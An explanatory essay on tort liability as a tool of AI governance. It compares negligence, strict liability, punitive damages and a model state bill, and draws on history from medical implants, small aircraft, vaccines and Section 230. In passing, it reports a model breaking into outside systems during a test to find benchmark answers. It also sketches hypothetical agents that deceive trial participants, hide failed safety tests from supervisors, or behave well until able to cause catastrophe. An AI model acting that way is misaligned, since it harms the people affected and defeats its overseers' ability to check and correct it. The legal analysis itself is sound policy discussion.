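In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil prefers liability to a tax, partly because officials can count cigarettes, tons of carbon dioxide and computing operations but cannot measure how dangerous an AI model is before anything goes wrong. He contrasts AI with climate change, where economists can estimate the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. The reverse is more likely with AI, because the risk from one more training run is hard to estimate, but investigators can often work out whose model was involved in a disaster.

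### Care and the amount of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1980), uses taxi drivers to explain how the two main liability rules differ. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care never pays for an accident. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians, but fares don't include that cost, so people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident. They still drive carefully, but they also raise their fares to cover the remaining accidents, so people take fewer rides.

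Suppose each new version of an AI model has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of damage, and $20 million of testing lowers the chance to 0.2 percent. Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to test, since an untested version carries $100 million of expected damages. Under negligence, a developer that tests pays only the $20 million for testing. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay 0.2 percent of $10 billion in damages, or $20 million. If a version would earn $30 million before these costs, the developer would release it under negligence but not under strict liability.

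Strict liability costs developers more than negligence does because they must also pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions. If testing removed all of the risk, strict liability would slow AI no more than negligence would.

Weil argues that a developer that takes every possible precaution and then releases a dangerous model is not liable for negligence, because the victim cannot identify a precaution it failed to take. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 defense of negligence, replies that the release itself can be negligent. The British judge Lord Reid wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Negligence could therefore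 stop the worst releases, but developers would not be liable for the remaining risk of releases that a jury considers reasonable.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they call abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. The standard example is blasting with dynamite, because debris can hurt someone even when the crew does everything right. English law has a similar rule from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. The House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay although he had not been at fault.

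Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. The activity's value is no longer a factor, so a court could find frontier AI both very useful and abnormally dangerous.

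In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro thinks AI fits the doctrine. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and several other services during a test, apparently to find the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. Porcaro admits that a court might hesitate to apply the doctrine to stolen files, because it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage.

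The common-use condition may be a bigger obstacle. Courts have at times found dams, fireworks displays and the transport of hazardous substances to be common, and so exempt from strict liability. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls the condition a mistake, since a dangerous activity does more total harm when many people engage in it. He found no other country that has it, and concludes that the drafters of the first Restatement invented it in 1938. As long as American courts use it, AI developers can argue that dangerous models are becoming common. Ramakrishnan adds that courts usually apply strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. It may therefore not cover a developer whose customer uses a model to attack a power grid.

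A legislature can avoid these problems by declaring frontier AI abnormally dangerous.

### Damages that no company can pay

A company that cannot pay the full damages it owes is called judgment-proof. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected cost to society of $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion of assets can lose at most that amount, so its own expected cost is only $100 million. If the possible harm rose to $5 trillion, the developer's expected cost would stay the same.

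*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company with $100 billion could pay for 80 percent of the hurricane damage but less than 1 percent of the pandemic's cost.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion of assets can choose among three safety programs to reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The table adds the cost of each program to the expected damages:

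| Safety program | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society | Cost to the company under strict liability | Cost to the company under negligence, if courts require the $50 million program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million | $200 million |

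Under strict liability, the company picks the $10 million program. Under negligence, it picks the $50 million program, because complying frees it from all damages. Negligence loses this advantage if courts require the $200 million program, which is best for society, because the company would then do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Under either rule, the company expects to pay $60 million or less, which would not stop a profitable release.

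Liability could speed up a developer that is already in trouble. A company facing a ruinous lawsuit has little to lose, so it may rush out a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this "gambling for resurrection". He thinks a negligence standard reduces the temptation somewhat, because the company still has a chance of winning the lawsuit and would not want the jury to see it behaving recklessly.

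### Charging for catastrophes in smaller cases

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would also award damages beyond the victim's loss (punitive damages) for the catastrophe the developer risked.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this gives each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

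Some accidents reveal more about catastrophic risk than others, and the formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* takes this into account. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm, at the time of training or deployment, from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
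- E_P is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm by 1 percent. E_A is the average of this number over all the compensable harm.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent runs chemical plants and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion. Its developer also expects it to cause $50 million of ordinary damage, and it does. At one plant, the agent hides a failed safety test to keep production on schedule, and an explosion does $10 million of damage. At another, it misreads a sensor and ruins $40 million of goods. Halving the first kind of accident would require a more honest agent, which would also halve the catastrophic risk. Halving sensor errors would reduce that risk by only 5 percent. The average elasticity, weighted by damage, is 0.28.

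| | Hidden safety test | Misread sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's loss | $10 million | $40 million |
| Share of compensable harm | 20% | 80% |
| Elasticity | 1 | 0.1 |
| Punitive damages | $714 million | $286 million |

The punitive damages total $1 billion, equal to the full catastrophic risk, and most of the money goes to the plant where the agent was dishonest. A developer that fixes only the sensors avoids $40 million in ordinary damages, but N hardly changes, so it would then owe almost $1 billion in punitive damages for the explosion alone.

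The award depends heavily on how juries estimate C_T. In the drug trial, the developer pays $2 billion in total. If such a case had only a one in ten chance of reaching court, the developer's expected payment would be $200 million. To make it expect the full $2 billion, the jury has to award $20 billion. The formula gives this result if C_T is the harm the developer should have expected in advance, but Weil also suggests that juries could use the harm the system has actually done, which would reduce the award to $2 billion. If the chance of a case were one in a hundred, the correct award would be $200 billion, and the company with $100 billion would be judgment-proof again. Weil's method therefore works best when dangerous models cause many small accidents first.

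It would also require changing the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make these changes but that legislation would be faster and clearer.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), developing, training and releasing a frontier model would be an abnormally dangerous activity, and the developer would be strictly liable if the model caused any of the following:

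- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or in a way nobody expected. The law would apply if a resident of the state was harmed or if people in the state could use the model, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its data centers.

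These thresholds may be easier to reach than they sound, because deaths and injuries count over any twelve months and across all of a developer's models. If 100 million people ask a chatbot for medical advice in a year and one in a million dies because of a wrong answer, the developer reaches 100 deaths without any single disaster. At $10 million per death, it would owe $1 billion, with no reduction for lives the chatbot saved. That is about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

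However, the drug trial and both chemical plant accidents would fall below the thresholds. The bill also adds no punitive damages and doesn't require insurance. It makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes, the cases in which they are most likely to be unable to pay the damages. Existing law would still govern smaller incidents that could serve as warnings.

The bill's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, though each state could choose another number. The threshold applies to developers, although the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes it as a test for models. A company that has made one training run above the threshold would be responsible for all its models that could cause a catastrophe, even those trained with less compute. This would cover most of the models that a per-model threshold misses,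 but a company that never makes such a large run would be exempt, however capable its models became.

A developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by that model or its derivatives. Because the developer cannot take the weights back, this liability would make companies more hesitant to release them. AI advances quickly enough that by the end of the five years, most people who wanted a capable model for an attack would have a better one.

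Startups, customers, universities, cloud providers and passive investors would be exempt. A parent company would be liable only if it managed the AI work day to day. Google would therefore be liable for Google DeepMind's models, but Amazon would not be liable for Anthropic's just because it had invested in the company.

The bill would also void contracts in which a customer promises to reimburse the developer for these damages. The wording covers anyone "other than a frontier AI developer" who agrees to indemnify one. Read literally, that includes insurers, who indemnify their clients, so a legislature should probably add an exception for them.

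### Making other developers pay

Sometimes more than one developer contributes to a dangerous model. Suppose a company trains a model, a second frontier developer makes it more capable, and the model then causes $60 billion of damage. A court assigns 70 percent of the responsibility to the first company and 30 percent to the second. Under joint and several liability, which the bill adopts, victims can collect the whole $60 billion from either company. If they collect it from the first, that company can claim $18 billion from the second. If the second is bankrupt, the first bears that $18 billion too. This risk gives the first company a reason to be careful about whom it works with.

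The bill applies joint liability only to frontier developers that helped make the model, so the rule adds nothing when one company did all the work. Friedman would go further and make rival developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot, which he calls shared residual liability. He modeled it on state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of insurers that fail. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it poses, which officials could estimate from its compute, model size and AI revenue.

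Suppose five developers each have $100 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a separate $1 trillion catastrophe. With ordinary strict liability, each developer's expected loss is $100 million. With shared residual liability, the risk from its four rivals adds $400 million, for a total of $500 million. Victims could collect $500 billion after a catastrophe instead of $100 billion.

But a developer's own recklessness still costs it only $100 million in expectation. The other $400 million depends on what its rivals do. Friedman hopes that developers would therefore monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. Such agreements could slow development if the companies used them to limit one another's pace. A developer could also reduce its share by using less compute, and that part of the scheme would work like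 a small compute tax.

Spreading the loss could make developers less careful, since others would pay for part of their mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to charge rivals only after the responsible company has used up its own assets. He is not sure this is wise for AI, because the failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less careful competitor might acquire its staff and technology.

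### Proving that the model caused the harm

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove that its model caused the harm, which can be difficult. After an attack on a water system, for example, the developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded without AI. The developer's logs may settle the question if the attackers used its own service, but there may be no logs if they ran open weights on their own computers. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards a developer for releasing open weights, the riskier way to release a model.

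Under negligence, the victim has to prove even more. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the model works. Weil sees this as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the victim would have followed a warning. Judges are most willing to do this when the company was clearly careless. Under strict liability, where carelessness doesn't matter, they might insist on stronger proof that the model caused the injury.

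Better records would help under both rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy at AI companies makes it hard to assign liability, and proposes safety documentation based on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill that would require victims to show a defect in the model, would make developers keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The catastrophe bill has no such requirement and would be stronger with one.

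### Slow courts and uncertain estimates

Lawsuits take years, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. But a clear statute can change developers' behavior long before the first verdict because, as Weil points out, they respond to the damages they expect. Damages due years from now still deter less than immediate ones. If a developer discounts future costs at 8 percent a year, $1 billion of damages due in five years counts as $680 million today. It may count for even less with executives who expect to have left by then.

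Juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that AI evaluators estimate the chance that a model could cause each kind of disaster and the chance that it would do so if it could. Juries would hear from experts on both sides, and they would know more than a regulator did before release because they would have seen how the model failed. Weil adds that every policy against catastrophic AI risk depends on some estimate of the size of that risk, even if nobody states it.

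The problem is that estimates of the risk can vary widely. If one expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in a million, punitive damages could be $10 billion or $10 million. A compute tax depends on the same guess, but legislators make it once and publish the rate. Under Weil's plan, each jury might reach a different estimate, which developers would have to predict.

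### Hidden warnings

A developer can avoid lawsuits by making its models safer or by making their failures harder to notice. The company behind the chemical plant agent could train it to stop hiding failed tests, or it could accidentally train it to hide them better. In the second case, the company would face fewer lawsuits, but the risk of a catastrophe would be just as high.

The elasticities in Weil's formula are meant to prevent this by putting most of the punitive damages on accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. That works as long as some of those accidents still reach court. If a developer eliminates them all without removing the underlying danger, it pays nothing. Weil accepts that liability works poorly when developers expect few warnings or when the cheapest way to prevent small harms does little about large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect either. Both seem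 plausible, because an AI system with long-term plans would have a reason to behave well until it could do serious damage.

Liability also discourages companies from looking for danger, because a test that reveals a risk gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially harmful in AI, where developers have most of the expertise and society depends on them to investigate. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer failed to look for a harm or disclose it, and could make directors personally liable for some catastrophes if the company had not hired independent evaluators. He still concludes that liability cannot replace rules that apply before release.

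No court would be left to award damages after human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe could still overwhelm the legal system. Weil's main reply is that courts could award punitive damages in earlier cases, before any such catastrophe. Another is compulsory insurance, since an insurer would charge for some of the risk when a system is deployed. Without either measure, strict liability has almost no effect on the risk of the worst outcomes.

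### Useful systems with real risks

A developer that pays for all the harm its models do but cannot charge for all their benefits may hold back models that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a medical chatbot that makes a reasonable but wrong diagnosis. He also describes an open-weight model that is good at finding security flaws. It helps some attackers, but it may help defenders more.

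Weil and Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy does not change how a model handles a particular request. If a developer could owe damages for an answer about drug doses, it still has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its research grant. The subsidy would have to reward the answer itself, and no government could do that for every use of a general-purpose model.

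Mark Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) describes a related problem in product liability. If a developer adds a filter to block harmful content, a court could treat every failure of the filter as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. This problem would matter less under the catastrophe bill, because the developer would be liable with or without a filter.

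The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that varied state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers, according to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025). The bill's compute trigger exempts small developers. People who want to slow frontier AI will see some of the lost development at the companies it covers as a benefit, but those companies could also respond by refusing medical questions while training larger models as fast as before.

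### When liability slows development

Liability slows development only if training or releasing a model remains expensive after the developer has taken every worthwhile precaution. That expense depends on the remaining risk and on how much of the damage the developer can pay for. The table treats expected damages as a surcharge on Anthropic's compute spending of almost $40 billion a year. It assumes risk rises in proportion to compute, with an elasticity of 1 and effective compute growing 24-fold a year.

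| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Delay if the developer can lose at most $100 billion | Delay if it faces the full expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 3 days | 26 days |
| 1 in 10 | 26 days | 4.7 months |

In the last case, the full expected harm is $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualized revenue. The company would probably stop training such models, so the true effect could be much larger than 4.7 months.

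The effect of liability depends on how much risk developers believe there is. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million has almost no reason to slow down, so liability slows the most worried developers first and may let the least worried ones take the lead. Even worried developers may not slow down much. Friedman reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Anthropic trains frontier models anyway. People who already accept a risk to their own lives may not change course because of a risk to their company's assets. Investors and lenders might, since they can put their money elsewhere.

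Liability can also cause delay when waiting is the best precaution. Suppose three more months of testing would lower the chance of $100 billion in damage from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A developer that could pay the damages would save an expected $500 million by waiting. It would wait if the new model would earn less than $500 million in profit over those three months, or $2 billion a year, and release it now if it would earn more. The same liability therefore causes less delay as models become more profitable.

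Strict liability affects training less than release. The bill covers training and internal use, but a developer pays only if someone gets hurt, and few training runs hurt outsiders directly. A developer could keep a risky model inside the company and use it to build the next one. Foreign developers may also escape liability unless their governments agree to enforce American judgments. Weil has proposed a treaty for this but doubts it is feasible.

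Liability also doesn't charge a developer for making its competitors hurry. In one of Weil's examples, Meta releases an open model, Chinese labs learn from it and get closer to the frontier, and OpenAI responds by taking less care and releasing a model that causes harm. OpenAI might have to pay, but no court would hold Meta responsible. A tax on research compute would charge both companies for their part in the race, whether or not anyone could trace the harm back to them.

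## Industries that were sued and industries that were shielded

Strict liability for frontier AI has no track record, but other American industries have been through something similar. Suppliers of medical implants, small aircraft and childhood vaccines faced a surge of lawsuits between the 1970s and the 1990s, and Congress later gave each of these industries partial protection. It had already limited the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957. Internet companies received partial protection in 1996, before most of today's large ones existed.

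### Five cents' worth of polymer

In the 1980s Vitek made the leading American implant for the jaw joint. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, whose polymer Vitek had used. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report that each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and that DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from jaw implants in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

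Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling to makers of any permanent implant, including heart valves, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey from the time, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers gave up little revenue by leaving, since implants brought in only about 0.005 percent as much as their other markets.

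Galasso and Luo describe the supplier's decision with a small model. The material costs nothing to produce, the keenest implant maker would pay 1 for a unit, and at price p the supplier sells 1 − p units. Each unit also carries an expected legal cost of l. The supplier's profit is

(p − l) × (1 − p), which is highest at p = (1 + l) / 2

Without liability, the price is 0.5 and the supplier sells 0.5 units. If the legal cost l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and sales fall to 0.25. Once l reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market, but it continues as before in its other markets, which don't have the legal cost.

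To measure the damage, the two economists took 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995, in almost 2,700 narrow technical classes. They compared the classes that were mostly implants with the rest, leaving out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears could have reduced demand for them. Patenting in the two groups moved in parallel before 1990. After that, the average implant class had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would otherwise have had, a fall of 36 percent. The gap kept growing until 1995 as more suppliers left.

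Implant patenting by American companies fell even relative to patenting by foreign companies, which faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States. This suggests that implant makers' fear of being sued themselves does not fully explain the decline. The main difference between the two groups was that the foreign companies could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

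Congress protected the suppliers in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. In the act's findings, now in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, Congress found that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable but that suppliers had left the market anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. Under the act, a supplier can get a lawsuit dismissed early unless it helped to design, test or produce the implant, or its own material was defective.

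Implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices within four or five years. The act may not be the only cause of the recovery, because companies had also found new suppliers and signed contracts to cover their suppliers' legal costs. Patenting did not rise above its old level, as it would have if companies had saved up inventions while patenting was down, so the overhang that felipecalerof worries about does not seem to have built up here.

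### When liability encourages research

Lawsuits against the maker of a product have had milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing mass litigation over one category of device was 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in that category while the litigation lasted, which was about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. The companies did not slow down in neighboring categories or file fewer patents. The devices they introduced during and after the litigation were also safer than the earlier ones.

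These companies delayed products but continued their research. If AI developers did the same, the public would get new models later, but the developers would have them just as early.

Liability can even increase research, because a company that pays for injuries has a reason to look for safer designs. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low and moderate levels of expected liability costs, companies with higher costs introduced more new products, and at very high levels they introduced fewer. For the average company, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The study compared companies at one time, so part of the pattern could arise because research-heavy companies make riskier products. But a study by Galasso and Luo also found evidence that liability can encourage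 innovation. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, device patenting fell, probably because doctors became less interested in technology that prevents injuries.

This is a mixed result for someone who wants to slow AI. Moderate liability might make developers spend more on safety research, but it might not slow them at all. Some research on making models reliable also makes them more useful, so liability could even speed developers up.

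### The collapse of small aircraft

General aviation covers civilian flying outside the airlines, from crop dusting to business jets. American manufacturers shipped 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Cessna, the largest maker of piston-engine planes, stopped producing them in 1986, and its competitor Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

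The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. The industry's spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Manufacturers could be sued over any plane they had ever built, and one suit against Cessna involved a plane that was 47 years old. Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA* describes how insurers cut coverage until Piper had to insure itself completely and Beech had to cover the first $100 million a year. Beech studied 203 crashes over four years and found that government investigators had not attributed any of them to its design or manufacturing, yet the company had spent an average of $530,000 on each.

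The three big manufacturers said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for every plane they built. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, object to this calculation. If a company has 100,000 planes in service, builds 200 more and pays $20 million for insurance, it can report a cost of $100,000 per new plane. But most of the $20 million covers older planes, and the cost per plane in service is $200.

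The objection matters because a company can't escape liability for old planes by building fewer new ones. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits in the eight years when it made no piston planes. The only lawsuits that should affect the decision to build a new plane are those it will cause. GAO's figures allow a rough estimate of their cost. The industry's $210 million, spread over about 200,000 planes, is about $1,000 per plane per year, or almost $30,000 over an average life of 28 years. That is about a quarter of the price of a new single-engine plane in 1990, which is much less than the manufacturers' figure but still a heavy burden.

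The collapse also has other explanations. Production had fallen by half before, from nearly 16,000 planes in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970, without a liability crisis. Tarry and Truitt argue that the 1978 peak was unsustainable. Dealers had bought planes expecting inflation to raise their value, and flight schools had ordered more because veterans were rushing to use training benefits they expected to lose. Manufacturers then had to compete with thousands of nearly new planes just as a deep recession began. GAO's experts also cited rising fuel and maintenance costs, the repeal of a tax credit for business investment, and competition from other expensive hobbies.

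### What the 1994 aircraft law changed

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for most planes once they were 18 years old. A new part starts its own 18-year liability period. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, calculate that the act ended manufacturers' liability for 65 percent of the fleet on the day it passed.

Cessna reopened its piston production lines in 1996. Total shipments tripled to 2,816 in 2000. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had dropped from about 900 in the early 1980s to 80. GAO's experts rated the act as the biggest reason for the recovery in manufacturing, although three of the six worked for aviation associations. A strong economy and a new way for companies to buy shares in a business jet also helped. The average price of a new piston plane still rose by 25 percent after inflation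 between 1994 and 1999.

The industry never returned to its old size. Manufacturers delivered 1,782 piston planes in 2025, according to AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025*, about an eighth of the 1978 figure. If lawsuits had been the main cause of the collapse, three decades of protection should have brought back more of the lost production. The lawsuits probably made a bad slump worse and kept Cessna out of the market for longer.

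The act also let economists study how liability affects safety. When a plane turns eighteen, its design stays the same, but its owner can no longer sue the manufacturer. Helland and Tabarrok found that the probability of an accident then fell, by 13.6 percent in their final estimate, as Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) reports. Owners flew the older planes less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. This suggests that making developers pay for all harm could leave some of their customers less careful, though that matters little when the victims are strangers who never used the model.

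Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that liability can also reduce safety. They attribute a 90 percent fall in sales of new planes to liability, and estimate that the accident rate rose by 25 to 35 percent because pilots were flying older planes. That estimate assumes liability caused the whole fall in sales, which Tarry and Truitt would dispute. Liability could similarly make AI less safe if it delayed a new model with better safeguards and customers kept using the old one.

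But the lawsuits also exposed a real danger. According to Beech's records from the 1950s, the unusual V-shaped tail on its Bonanza saved about $1,000 per plane. Government engineers had worried about the tail since that decade, and planes kept breaking up in flight. Tarry and Truitt say Beech dealt with the problem only after it lost a major case in 1985, more than 25 years after the first warnings. With an 18-year limit, many of the owners could not have sued.

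### Vaccines and a charge per dose

In the early 1980s, many American parents believed that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) had caused brain damage in their children. Manufacturers faced nine lawsuits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, and two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The Supreme Court recounted these figures in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

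Lederle stayed in the market by raising its price. In 1986 it charged $11.40 a dose and said that $8 of this was for liability. Most customers had to pay, because states required the vaccine for school and hardly anyone else sold it.

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families must take their claims to a special federal court before they can sue a manufacturer. They don't have to show that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless, and for injuries on an official list they don't have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. Compensation comes from an excise tax on each dose. The tax on DTP was $4.56 at first. The rate is now 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so $2.25 for a shot against measles, mumps and rubella. Families who reject the court's decision can still sue on some grounds, but since *Bruesewitz* they can't claim that the manufacturer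 should have used a safer design.

The manufacturers that remained kept producing, and safer pertussis vaccines replaced the old one in the 1990s. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies favorable to vaccines led, on average, to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. One of the three was the 1986 act, but the other two increased demand for hepatitis B and flu vaccines, so the average doesn't show how much the act's protection from lawsuits achieved by itself.

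A vaccine maker can bear a tax on each dose more easily than lawsuits with the same average cost, because it knows the amount in advance and can add it to the price. Replacing AI developers' liability with a similar charge per token would therefore slow them less than liability would, even if victims received as much. Officials can adjust the vaccine tax as claims come in each year, but that approach would not work for catastrophes.

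### Section 230 and the internet

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy was responsible for a defamatory message from one of its users. Prodigy removed offensive messages from its boards, so the court treated it as a publisher. CompuServe, which did not review its users' messages, had won a similar case in 1991. The two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate at all.

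Congress reversed this the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, an online service is not legally the publisher of what other people post on it, and it can remove posts without losing this protection. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright or anything the service helps to create.

Courts soon read Section 230 broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company, but new messages kept appearing. Under older law, a bookseller who knows that a book is defamatory can be liable for selling it, and Zeran argued that the same rule applied to a company he had warned. In 1997 a federal appeals court decided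 that Section 230 blocked this claim too, and most other courts followed. A year later, another court ruled that the law protected America Online from a lawsuit over a gossip column it had paid for.

This protection is valuable because each post earns so little. Suppose a website makes a tenth of a cent per post, and one post in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $5,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is half a cent per post, five times the revenue. The website would have to check posts before they appeared, charge its users or close.

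Section 230's effect on investment is much harder to measure. The law took effect everywhere in the United States on the same day, at the start of an investment boom that also included online shops with no user posts. A 2019 report by the Copia Institute, produced with the trade group NetChoice, compared American companies that host other people's content with European ones, which can be liable once they know about illegal material. The American companies were five times as likely to raise more than $10 million. But American startups of nearly every kind find it easier to raise money than European ones, so the law explains at most part of the difference. Video and music sites also attracted plenty of investment, although Section 230 does not cover copyright. They relied on a weaker protection from 1998, which requires them to remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

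The best comparable study is about copyright. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could store recordings for its customers on its own servers without itself infringing copyright, which also made cloud storage legally safer. The economist Josh Lerner compared venture funding for cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated in 2011 that the ruling had brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. Investors seem to respond when a legal risk disappears, though the amount is small by the standards of frontier AI.

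Some evidence also comes from removing protection. In 2018 Congress removed part of the legal protection for websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days, before the president had signed the law, and kept the rest of its site running. Like DuPont, it gave up a small part of its business that had become too risky.

An AI model generates its own answers, so Section 230 probably doesn't cover them. This is one reason for proposals to give AI companies their own liability shield.

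### When companies leave and when they pay

Companies stopped selling a risky product when the legal risk was large compared with what they earned from it and they could drop it without hurting the rest of their business. DuPont kept winning in court, but its legal bill was thousands of times its revenue from supplying jaw implant makers. The implant makers then suffered because they could not replace their suppliers.

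Companies stayed when the product was central to their business or customers had to accept a higher price. Lederle could charge several times as much for its vaccine, and the device companies in the 2024 study went back to introducing devices at their normal rate after seven years of litigation. Cessna was in between because its customers could buy used planes instead of new ones.

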